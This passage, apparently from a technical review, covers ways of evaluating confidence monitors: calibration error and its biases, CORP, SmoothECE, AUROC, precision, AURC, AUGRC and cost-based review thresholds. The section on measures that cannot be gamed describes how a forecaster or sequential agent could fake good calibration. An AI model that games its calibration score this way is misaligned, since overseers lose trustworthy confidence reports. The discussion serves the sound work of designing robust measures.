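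The size of the effect follows from the variance of independent outcomes. An answer with probability p of being right has variance p(1 − p), and the variances in a bin add. For 100 answers at 0.9, the total is 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9, so the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 3, or 0.03 as a share of the bin. The average absolute deviation of a roughly normal quantity is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which gives 0.024. Since this holds for every bin, the expected ECE is also about 0.024.

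If we repeated the test many times, ECE would fall between roughly 0.013 and 0.035 in 95% of them. A reported ECE of 0.03 on such a test is therefore not evidence of miscalibration. The bias also grows with the number of bins. The expected ECE would be 0.008 with one bin of 1,000 answers and about 0.07 with a hundred bins of ten. Quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves the bias, so a monitor tested on more questions can look better calibrated than an identical one tested on fewer.

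The bias is greatest for well-calibrated monitors, because when a bin's true gap is zero, chance can only make the observed gap larger. If the true gap is 0.3, chance makes the observed gap larger about as often as smaller, so the average is about right.

Murphy's terms have similar biases. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that the standard calculation overestimates reliability, underestimates uncertainty and can either overestimate or underestimate resolution. In the example above, the true reliability and resolution are both practically zero. By chance, the observed reliability averages 0.0009 and the observed resolution 0.0008, while the observed uncertainty averages slightly less than 0.09. A careless reader might wrongly conclude that the monitor was slightly miscalibrated and that it could tell some of its right answers from its wrong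 ones.

One can estimate the chance part of each squared gap and subtract it. For a bin of n answers with an observed success rate r, the estimate is r(1 − r)/(n − 1), or 0.0009 here. The corrected figure can be slightly negative when the observed gaps are smaller than chance usually produces. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can remove the bias from all three terms, but their corrected version has smaller biases than the standard one.

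### Isotonic regression and smoothing

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data determine the bins. Their method, CORP, assumes that answers with higher confidence are at least as likely to be right. It uses *isotonic regression*, which first orders the answers by confidence and treats each as its own block, with a success rate of 0 or 1. Whenever a block has a higher success rate than the next one, CORP merges the two and computes the success rate of the combined block, continuing until the rates never decrease as confidence rises.

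Suppose six answers in ascending order of confidence have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second answer was right and the third wrong, so they merge into a block with a rate of 1/2. The fourth was also wrong, so it joins them and the rate falls to 1/3. The final rates are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1. The diagram plots these rates against the original confidences, and each flat stretch is a bin determined by the data.

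In Niamey, one of the forecasts came from the 52-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose probability of rain is the share of its simulations that produce rain. CORP merged all its forecasts between 40% and 81% into a single bin, and it rained on 48% of those occasions. Replacing each forecast with its CORP rate also splits the Brier score into terms for miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, in the same way as Siegert's comparison of three sets of forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues found the following for four methods:

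| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Historical frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European ensemble had the worst Brier score, worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, but the second-best discrimination. Its main fault was that its probabilities did not match the observed frequencies, which recalibration could in principle fix.

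CORP treats reversed confidence differently from Murphy's decomposition. When monitor C swaps its two confidence values, Murphy's resolution term stays the same. CORP's discrimination term falls to zero, because CORP merges the two groups when the one with higher confidence has the lower success rate. This is reasonable for a user who trusts the order of the confidences, but *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results when the true success rate does not rise steadily with confidence.

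In simulations, CORP estimated the true success rates more accurately than every fixed or variable binning scheme its developers tried, at all sample sizes. But the simulated forecasts were all calibrated, so CORP's assumption was true in every case. CORP still has sampling bias because it fits the corrected rates to the same outcomes it scores them on, so even a calibrated monitor will usually show some miscalibration. The diagram can show how much to expect with *consistency bands*, which mark the range where the curve would usually fall if the stated confidences were correct. The bands assume independent outcomes, so they are likely to be too narrow for an agent whose mistakes come in runs.

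Błasiok and Nakkiran measure calibration without bins. At each point on the confidence scale, they average the differences between outcome and confidence, giving more weight to answers with confidence close to that point. Their measure, SmoothECE, is the mean absolute value of these averages, weighted by how many answers lie near each point. Small changes in confidence therefore change the score only slightly, whereas in a binned estimate they can move an answer across a boundary and change two bins at once.

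The result depends on the smoothing width, but a larger width never increases it. One width therefore equals the error it produces, and SmoothECE uses that width. If the error is 0.05, the width is also 0.05. In one illustration, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161, while SmoothECE was 0.138 with a margin of 0.016. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that an unrelated measure has the same name but uses a fixed width of 0.01. Chance also affects SmoothECE, because it takes absolute values of differences that are rarely exactly zero in a finite sample.

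### What miscalibration can cost a user

SmoothECE approximates the distance from a monitor to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, as defined in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022). This distance is the smallest average change in confidence that would make the monitor calibrated. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that a monitor can make serious errors even when this distance is small.

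To adapt their example, suppose a system gets 75% of its answers right and its monitor gives 0.749 to every right answer and 0.751 to every wrong one. Changing every score to 0.75 would make the monitor calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But suppose a user accepts only answers that score above 0.75, and loses 0.75 by accepting a wrong answer and 0.25 by rejecting a right one. This user would accept every wrong answer and reject every right one, losing 0.375 per answer on average. A user who knew that wrong answers got the higher score would lose nothing.

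ECE is 0.376 here when calculated exactly for each confidence value instead of in bins. Rossellini and colleagues prove that such a user loses at most this exact ECE by taking confidences at face value, compared with using the best rule based on the same confidences. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), by Hu and Wu, considers the worst case over a much wider range of decisions. It defines *calibration decision loss* as the most that any user with bounded gains and losses could gain from correcting the confidences.

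Nobody can reliably estimate the exact ECE from a finite sample when confidence varies continuously. Rossellini and colleagues therefore propose *cutoff calibration error*. For each interval of confidence, they calculate the absolute difference between the number of right answers and the sum of the confidences of all answers in that interval, then divide it by the total number of answers tested. The cutoff error is the largest value that any interval produces. It is 0.188 in the example, so it shows the problem that the distance hides.

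This measure gives a slightly weaker guarantee. A user who takes the confidences at face value does worse by at most twice the cutoff error than the best rule that never rejects an answer while accepting one with lower confidence. This restriction excludes odd rules, such as taking an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, but it also excludes the rule that would help the user in the example.

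*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) removes this restriction with a measure called SCDL, but its guarantee holds only if users follow a particular response rule instead of taking the confidences at face value. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and claims that it both bounds the loss and can be estimated reliably.

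### Measures that a forecaster can't game

A forecaster can lower ECE by withholding information. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that, under every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing each confidence with the average of all the confidences never raises the error, whatever the outcomes. Suppose the true chances of success are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports them exactly gives a different value each time, so without bins the ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks toward zero as the number of forecasts grows. Developers who select monitors by ECE may therefore choose the less informative one.

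A measure is *truthful* if reporting the true probabilities always gives the lowest expected error, as it does with proper scores. Hartline and colleagues found a truthful measure that, unlike the Brier score, is also a measure of calibration. For each cutoff between 0 and 1, it divides the answers into those with confidence below the cutoff and those at or above it, and adds up the differences between confidence and outcome in each group. It then squares the two sums, adds them and divides by the square of the number of answers. The score is the average of this result over all cutoffs.

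The measure works because it doesn't divide by the size of each group. For the calibrated monitor with 1,000 answers at 0.9, the expected squared sum is 9 in each of ten bins, or 90 in a single bin of 1,000. The total is 90 either way, so merging bins doesn't lower it. Dividing by bin size, as a squared version of ECE does, would make the chance error 0.0009 with ten bins but only 0.00009 with one. Under the new measure, a constant forecast can at best tie with the true probabilities, and only if it equals the average chance of success on the exact answers in the test.

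This guarantee assumes that the outcomes are independent and that the forecaster makes every forecast before seeing any outcome. An agent that learns whether each answer was right before it gives the next can still cheat, as *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) explains. Suppose it assigns 0.5 confidence to 100 answers and only 46 turn out to be right. If it then assigns 0.5 to eight answers it knows are right, 54 of the 108 answers are right and the ECE is zero. The paper proves that no valid calibration measure can be exactly truthful in this setting, though some are approximately truthful.

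A system that chooses its own answers could also achieve perfect calibration by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting a confidence of 0 in each, but its answers would be useless. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows more generally that a truthful measure for yes-or-no events stops being truthful when applied only to the confidence in a chosen class. Calibration results therefore need to appear next to accuracy.

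### Coverage and the probability integral transform

A monitor that predicts a quantity, such as the size of its next error, needs a different test. If it predicts ranges, as Scheinker's monitor does, the simplest check is *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 ranges that should each contain the outcome 90% of the time, but only 700 do. It then misses 300 outcomes instead of the expected 100, a gap too large for chance to explain. With only ten ranges, however, a perfectly calibrated monitor would cover seven or fewer outcomes about 7% of the time.

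If the outcomes follow a normal distribution around the centre of each range, we can also calculate how much wider the ranges should be. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side, while a range covering 70% extends only 1.036. The true spread is therefore about 1.59 times that implied by the monitor's ranges, and widening each range by 59% would bring coverage to 90%.

Coverage tests only one level of probability and doesn't show which side the misses fall on. The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, uses the whole predicted distribution. The PIT of an outcome is the probability that the monitor assigned to values at or below it, so an outcome at the monitor's predicted median has a PIT of 0.5. If the predicted distributions are correct, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5% below 0.05 and 5% above 0.95.

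In the example, the 300 misses might be split equally, with 15% of PIT values below 0.05 and 15% above 0.95. A histogram of the values would then be high at both ends, and the monitor should widen its ranges. Ranges that are too wide produce a hump in the middle instead. If all 300 misses had PIT values above 0.95, the monitor would be consistently predicting values that were too low, and it should raise its predictions.

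An even histogram is still a fairly weak test. A monitor that predicts the same historical distribution every time will pass it if conditions stay the same. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) discusses several definitions of calibration for numeric forecasts. The strictest requires that whenever a monitor predicts a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This can't be checked directly if the monitor never predicts the same distribution twice, and confidences need bins for the same reason.

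The measured miscalibration can depend heavily on how calibration is defined. Arnold and colleagues applied four decompositions to day-ahead forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport, which had a continuous ranked probability score of 0.75. The miscalibration term was 0.08, 0.16 or 0.18 under three of them. Under the strictest definition it was 0.75, the entire score, because each forecast occurred only once, so the corrected forecasts reproduced the outcomes.

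### Constant forecasts and errors that cancel

A monitor can be well calibrated even if it gives every answer the same confidence. Monitor A does this, so it appears on a reliability diagram as a single point on the diagonal. The diagram should therefore also show how many answers fall at each level of confidence.

A monitor can also be calibrated over all answers while making opposite errors in different subgroups. *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. The success rate is 70% in the first and 30% in the second, and the monitor gives every case a 0.5 probability of success. Half of all cases succeed, so ECE is zero, but the monitor is underconfident by 0.2 in the first group and overconfident by 0.2 in the second. If the first group were algebra problems and the second geometry problems, the monitor would be overconfident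 for anyone who used the system only for geometry.

Now suppose the monitor improves and gives 0.6 to the first group and 0.4 to the second. These values are closer to the true rates, so the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.22. But the errors no longer cancel, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.1, and a developer who relied on ECE would reject the improvement.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel even when a monitor's forecasts vary. A monitor might use the whole confidence scale but give 0.8 both to programming answers, which are right 90% of the time, and to legal answers, which are right 70% of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, the monitor is calibrated at 0.8 overall. This is a case of Kull and Flach's grouping loss, and correcting it requires information about the kind of answer. Numeric ranges can have the same fault, for example if 90% ranges cover every outcome on easy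 cases and 80% on hard ones.

Lavi and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically by clustering cases on features of the inputs or of the classifier's internal workings, then fitting a separate correction to each cluster. They tested six model sizes on each of six tabular datasets. The best clustered method had a better logarithmic score than the best ordinary method in all 36 comparisons, but the median improvement was only about 0.24%. Either little miscalibration was cancelling out in these data or the clusters did not capture it well.

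### How to report calibration

Calibration must be measured on data that was not used to train the monitor or correct its confidences. A method that adjusts confidences to match the success rate in each bin will naturally do well when tested on the same answers in the same bins, and Lavi and colleagues describe such a test as circular. They used 60% of each tabular dataset for training, 20% for fitting the corrections and 20% for testing.

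Evaluators should report the number of answers, the type and number of bins, and a confidence interval. They commonly find the interval by drawing many new samples from the tested answers, with replacement, and recalculating the error for each. If answers are related, as with several steps from one run of an agent, they should resample whole runs. For ECE, resampling adds chance variation to an estimate that is already too high, so it also helps to simulate outcomes from the stated confidences and calculate the ECE a calibrated monitor would get. An ECE of 0.03 is much stronger evidence of miscalibration if the simulated values average 0.005 than if they average 0.024.

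A second estimator without fixed bins, such as CORP or SmoothECE, helps show whether the result depends on the bins. The Brier score is also useful because a constant forecast can have an excellent ECE but will not get a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, these measures need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong grade for each answer, which most current benchmarks could already supply. Yet none of the nine recent technical reports and model cards they reviewed, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported calibration, although the earlier GPT-4 report did.

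Subgroups should cover the topics, languages or difficulty levels that matter to users, and should be chosen before anyone looks at the errors. Each subgroup's result also needs its own confidence interval. In a subgroup of 50 answers with a true success rate of 90%, the observed rate can be eight percentage points off by chance. A perfectly calibrated monitor tested on 20 subgroups at the 5% level will fail one test on average.

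## How error detection is measured and what a flag is worth

A calibrated monitor, such as monitor A, can still be useless for finding errors. Measuring error detection starts with a rule for which answers to flag, such as every answer with confidence below 0.8. The rule's *hit rate*, also called recall, is the share of wrong answers that it flags. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers that it flags.

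### The ROC curve

A threshold of 0.8 flags the 200 answers to which monitor C gives 0.6. These are 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 120 of the 900 right ones, so the hit rate is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate is 0.133. A threshold below 0.6 would flag nothing, and one above 0.975 would flag everything. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold rises. C's curve goes from (0, 0) to (0.133, 0.8) and then to (1, 1). The lines between these points are straight because a user could flag a random share of any group of tied answers.

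AUROC is the area under this curve. C's AUROC is 0.833, the sum of 0.053 for the triangle under the first line and 0.780 for the region under the second. A gives every answer the same confidence, so its curve is the diagonal and its AUROC is 0.5. B's curve reaches a hit rate of 1 before the first false alarm, so its AUROC is 1.0.

The area under the curve is also the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. If answers are flagged one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence, each wrong answer moves the curve up by 1/100 and each right answer moves it to the right by 1/900. The strip of area to the right of each upward step therefore counts the right answers with higher confidence than that wrong answer. Adding the strips together counts every such pair. Where right and wrong answers tie, the curve slopes, which gives each tied pair a weight of one half.

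AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare signals on different scales. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence a model reports with the share of its repeated attempts that reach the same answer. They chose AUROC over ECE and the Brier score because neither signal is reliable as a probability, even though higher values go with more correct answers.

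Rounding can lower AUROC by creating ties between confidence values. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its AUROC was 0.949 when they computed confidence with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. Many different confidence values were so close to 1 that rounding made them exactly 1.

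### Precision when errors become rare

A reviewer also needs to know how many flags will be false alarms, which AUROC doesn't show. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. For C it is 80 out of 200, or 40%. If π is the share of all answers that are wrong, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the system moves to easier questions and gets only 1% wrong, while h and f stay the same. Of 1,000 answers, 10 are wrong and C flags 8 of them. It also flags 13.3% of the 990 right answers, or 132. Precision falls to 8 out of 140, or about 6%, so a reviewer would find one error in every 17 or 18 flags instead of two in every five. The AUROC is still 0.833 because the hit rate depends only on the wrong answers and the false-alarm rate only on the right ones.

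Getting precision back to 40% at the same hit rate would require a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, about a tenth of C's. For this reason, *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC when one class is rare and the user must limit the proportion of false positives among the detections. It uses an area based on that proportion instead.

Monitors with the same AUROC can also differ in precision at a single base rate. With 100 errors in 1,000 answers again, suppose monitor E flags 100 answers, of which 70 are wrong, while monitor F flags 400, including all 100 errors. Each uses two confidence values, as C does, so its AUROC is (1 + h − f)/2. E has h = 0.7 and f = 0.033, and F has h = 1 and f = 0.333, so both have C's AUROC of 0.833. But E's precision is 70% and F's is 25%. E suits a team with little time for reviews, but a team that must catch every error would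 be better off with F.

### Answering only when confident

Many systems use *selective prediction*, answering when their confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstaining or passing the question on. The two usual measures are *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies both measures to language models.

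If C's system answers only when its confidence is 0.975, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 20 errors in 800 answers, or 2.5%. If it also answers a random half of the doubtful questions, coverage rises to 90% and risk to 6.7%. At full coverage the risk is 10%. A's risk is 10% at every level of coverage because abstaining at random doesn't change the error rate. B's risk is zero up to 90% coverage, then rises to 10% at full coverage.

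A system's accuracy on the first-order task limits how much selection can help. If the system gets a share p of all questions right and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on those it answers can't exceed p/c, however good its monitor. The model in the conjecture study solved 10.3% of its problems, so no monitor could have selected half of them with a success rate above 21%.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report an example of this ceiling in *One Score, Two Decisions*, where they gave language models the recorded symptoms of patients with rare diseases. On the rarest diseases, eight small open-weight models each ranked the correct diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of cases. Even a perfect monitor that selected 10% of the cases could therefore reach at most 46% accuracy on them, below the researchers' 50% target. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence ranged from near chance to 0.90,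 but even an AUROC of 0.90 could not make the target attainable. Larger models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 15.8% to 22.4% of cases, which was high enough to make the target possible.

### The dispute over AURC

The *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it in 2022 as the main measure of failure detection because AUROC can mislead when comparing monitors that come with different versions of the underlying system.

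Suppose a change to C's system turns 100 of its confident right answers into wrong ones, and the monitor marks all 100 as doubtful. The system now makes twice as many errors, but its AUROC rises from 0.833 to 0.875 because the new errors are easy to detect. AURC correctly gets worse, going from 0.033 to 0.057.

Jaeger and colleagues found a real case in which the method with the better AUROC had the worse AURC. ConfidNet, a network trained to estimate confidence, had a better AUROC on two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, than a method that averages predictions over random variations of the classifier. But the averaging method also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was lower, and so better, on both datasets: 0.0052 versus 0.0053 on CIFAR-10, and 0.067 versus 0.073 on CIFAR-100. A user who wants few undetected errors should prefer the averaging method, though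 its lead on CIFAR-10 was tiny.

Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues, a group that included Jaeger, reported serious flaws in AURC. Their paper, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), showed that AURC gives too much weight to errors at very high confidence. The most confident answer is the only one included at the lowest coverage, one of two at the next level, one of three at the next, and so on. If that answer is wrong, it adds 0.0075 to AURC in a test of 1,000 answers, while an error in the middle of the ranking adds only 0.0007. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the general rule that an error's weight grows logarithmically toward the top of the ranking.

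Their alternative replaces selective risk with *generalized risk*, the share of all outputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. One early error can't dominate because the denominator is always the total number of outputs in the test. The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the rate of undetected errors averaged over all levels of coverage. An error at the top of the ranking counts about twice as much as one in the middle, instead of eleven times as much as it does with selective risk.

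Three invented rankings of 20 answers, similar to an example by Traub and colleagues, show the difference. Rank 1 is the answer with the highest confidence.

| Ranking | Ranks of the wrong answers | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 0.750 | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| Y | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.750 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Z | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0.733 | 0.106 | 0.081 |

Z's system makes more errors than X's and its monitor ranks them worse, yet Z has a much better AURC. AUGRC puts Z last.

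On CIFAR-10, too, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, largely because four of its 446 errors were among its most confident predictions. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC may therefore penalise a monitor most heavily for labelling mistakes. Across six datasets and 13 ways of computing confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

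For right-or-wrong outcomes, AUGRC has a simple formula in terms of accuracy a and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

If we draw two outputs at random, the first term is half the chance that one is right and the other is wrong but has higher confidence. The second term is half the chance that both outputs are wrong.

 For monitors A, B and C, AUGRC is 0.050, 0.005 and 0.020, while AURC is 0.100, 0.005 and 0.033.

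In the formula, accuracy a is fixed for monitors attached to the same system, so AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. It adds information only when accuracy differs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that improving AUROC doesn't always improve selective accuracy, measured by the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which carries the same information as AURC. AURC reflects errors at the very top of the confidence ranking better than AUGRC does, which matters to someone who will act only on the most confident 5% of answers.

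*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that a system with many errors has a high AURC even if its monitor separates them perfectly, so it rescales AURC to put a perfect ranking at 0 and a random one at 1. C scores 0.29 on this scale. But for a given system the rescaled figure is a linear function of AURC, so it still weights confident errors heavily, which is why Traub and colleagues reject this kind of correction.

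AUGRC seems the better choice for comparing methods across systems when nobody yet knows the coverage level, particularly if the answer key may contain mistakes. Some researchers report both areas, as in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026).

### Missed errors at 10, reviews at 1

None of these areas includes the costs of errors and reviews. Suppose a missed error costs 10, and a review costs 1 and always corrects the error. Without a monitor, a user could accept all 1,000 answers, at a cost of 10 for each of the 100 errors, or review all 1,000, at a cost of 1 each. Both policies cost 1,000 in total, as does reviewing any random share of the answers. A monitor's error-detection utility is the amount by which it reduces that total.

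Suppose a missed error carries a loss of 10 and a review carries a loss of 1. If confidence p is calibrated, accepting an answer without review has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), so reviewing is better whenever p is below 0.9. In general, if a review carries a loss of r and a missed error a loss of m, the threshold is 1 − r/m.

C's confidence is below 0.9 for its doubtful answers and above 0.9 for the rest, so the user reviews only the doubtful ones. The user pays 200 for reviews and 200 for the 20 missed errors, a total of 400. A's confidence is exactly at the threshold, so reviewing and accepting cost the same and A's confidence saves the user nothing. B gives every answer at least 0.99, so a user who trusted its confidence would accept every answer and pay 1,000.

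But suppose the user first checks a random sample of 100 of B's answers. About ten will have a confidence of 0.99, and all of those will be wrong. The user can then move the threshold to between 0.99 and 1.00, so that each 1,000 answers require 100 reviews and no errors are missed. The cost falls to 100, the lowest possible, because every error needs a review.

| Monitor | AUROC | Cost at face value | Cost with a refitted threshold |
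|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1.0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| C | 0.833 | 400 | 400 |
| C with its confidences halved | 0.833 | 1,000 | 400 |
| D | 0.64 | 748 | 748 |

Monitor D has a slightly better Brier score than C but costs nearly twice as much here because it identifies only 28 of the errors. Halving C's confidences puts them all below 0.9, so a user who believed them would review everything.

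The last column depends on the ROC curve, the base rate and the costs, but not on the confidence numbers. Discrimination therefore limits how much a monitor could save. Calibration lets a user achieve that saving by setting the threshold from the costs alone, without checking any answers first.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. That is right for a user who has no checked answers and must rely on the stated confidence. It is much less convincing where checked answers are easy to get, since a small sample is enough to make B the best monitor in the table. A team that reviews a fixed number of answers a day doesn't even need a threshold, because it can start with the lowest-confidence answers and stop when it reaches that number.

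### When a flag isn't worth acting on

C's flags save money only when a missed error costs between 2.5 and 40 times as much as a review. Below that range, accepting every answer, even the doubtful ones, is cheaper. Above it, reviewing every answer is cheaper, because 2.5% of the other answers are wrong. The saving is greatest, at 600, when a missed error costs 10 times as much as a review.

C, E and F have the same AUROC, and at that ratio they also all cost 400, because the false alarms they avoid happen to balance the errors they miss. The costs differ at other ratios. If a missed error costs only 5, E is the cheapest at 250, followed by C at 300 and F at 400. If it costs 50, F still costs 400 because it misses nothing, while acting on C's flags costs 1,200 and on E's 1,600, both more than reviewing all 1,000 answers without the monitor.

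The base rate can have the same effect. On the easier questions, where 1% of answers are wrong, a user who accepted everything would lose 100 from ten errors. Acting on C's flags would mean 140 reviews and two missed errors, for a total loss of 160. Only about 6% of the flags prevent a loss of 10, so the average flag is worth about 0.57, less than the loss of 1 from each review.

C's numbers are also no longer calibrated on these questions, because 94% of the answers it marks 0.6 are right. A recalibrated monitor would mark them 0.94, above the threshold of 0.9, and the user would correctly accept them. Setting a threshold from costs is therefore safe only if the monitor is calibrated on the questions the system currently receives.

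Costs can also vary between errors. Suppose the 80 errors that C flags are trivial and cost 2 each, while the 20 it misses are serious and cost 42 each. The average is still 10, but the total cost is now 1,040 with C's flags and 1,000 without them. AUROC, AURC and AUGRC, calculated in the usual way from right-or-wrong grades, would not change.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, built a test of 15,000 questions for language models around this problem. Other language models judged which questions would have the worst consequences if a model got them wrong, and the researchers converted these judgments into a cost L for each question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and refusing a question that has an answer loses a fixed amount R. Answering is then worthwhile if the chance p of being right satisfies

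p − (1 − p)L ≥ −R, or p ≥ (L − R)/(1 + L).

With R = 2, as in the main experiments, answering requires a confidence of at least 0.73 when L = 10 and 0.97 when L = 100. The formula differs from the 1 − r/m above because right answers earn a reward here and refusing doesn't produce a corrected answer.

Half of the questions had no proper answer, and refusing those also scored 1. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5. But it refused only 62% of the unanswerable ones, while GPT-5 refused 80%, and its overall utility score was slightly lower, at 0.730 compared with 0.735. These scores used only each model's decision to answer or refuse. When Lei and colleagues instead ranked the responses of five models by self-reported confidence, the score rose by 0.029 to 0.065 in every comparison, so the stated confidence contained useful information that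 the decision alone did not.

Such results depend on the penalties chosen. The ranking of the models was fairly stable for values of R between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially at 16 and above. The penalties are also uncertain, since human and machine rankings of the consequences on 1,500 questions agreed clearly but not perfectly (correlation 0.71).

Reviews may not correct every error either. If reviewers caught only 70% of the errors they looked at, using C's flags would cost 640 instead of 400. The best policy without a monitor would still cost 1,000, so the saving would fall from 600 to 360. In physical systems, the response to a flag may be something other than a review. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) describes monitors that predict safety violations in machines such as autonomous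 vehicles, so that the system can switch to a failsafe mode in time. A false alarm there causes an unnecessary switch, which may itself be dangerous on a busy road.

### What to report

Evaluators should report the AUROC together with the number of right and wrong outputs used to calculate it. With 100 errors, a measured hit rate of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points. With ten errors, the standard error is 13 points, so a test of 1,000 answers from a system that is 99% accurate gives little evidence of how well its monitor detects errors.

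Researchers should also report precision and recall at a stated threshold, along with the base rate. If they choose the threshold using labelled answers, they need to measure its performance on a separate set. Readers who expect a different base rate can then calculate precision from the formula above, provided the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

The risk–coverage curve shows risk and coverage at other thresholds. The area under the curve (AURC) cannot replace it, because a monitor can do well at 50% to 70% coverage and badly at 80%, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) found in one of its experiments. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage as well as AURC.

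Small choices in the calculation can affect the result. When answers have equal confidence, *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over every order in which they could appear, so the result doesn't depend on their order in the file. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) does the same for AUGRC and warns that two common ways of computing the area under the curve can disagree about which system is better.

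Calibration results belong in the same report, under their own heading. According to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), studies of calibration usually omit risk–coverage results, and studies of selective prediction usually don't test whether the stated confidences match how often the predictions are correct. A reader who saw only B's risk–coverage results couldn't distinguish B from a monitor that is ready to use.

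Evaluators should compare the cost of acting on the flags with the cost of accepting everything or reviewing everything, whichever is lower. If they don't know the costs, they can plot the saving against the ratio of a missed error's cost to a review's cost. For C, the saving would rise from zero at a ratio of 2.5 to a peak at 10, then fall back to zero at 40. Users could look up the saving at their own ratio.

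## Image-classifier experiments on calibration and error detection

Image classifiers are convenient for testing whether better calibration brings better error detection. Their first-order task is to choose one label from a fixed list, so researchers can mark every answer right or wrong against an answer key. They can also train the same network in several ways and measure its calibration and error detection each time.

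### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a number called a *logit* for each possible label. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The network chooses the most probable label, and the probability of that label serves as its confidence.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that neural networks' confidences had become less trustworthy as the networks became more accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image categories, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%. A more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% and was overconfident. The likely cause is the training loss, which is the logarithmic score. Once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident in those labels. During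 part of one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on those images got worse.

*Temperature scaling* corrects a trained network's confidences by dividing every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. Developers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled images kept out of training. Dividing by T doesn't change which logit is largest, so the network gives the same answers as before.

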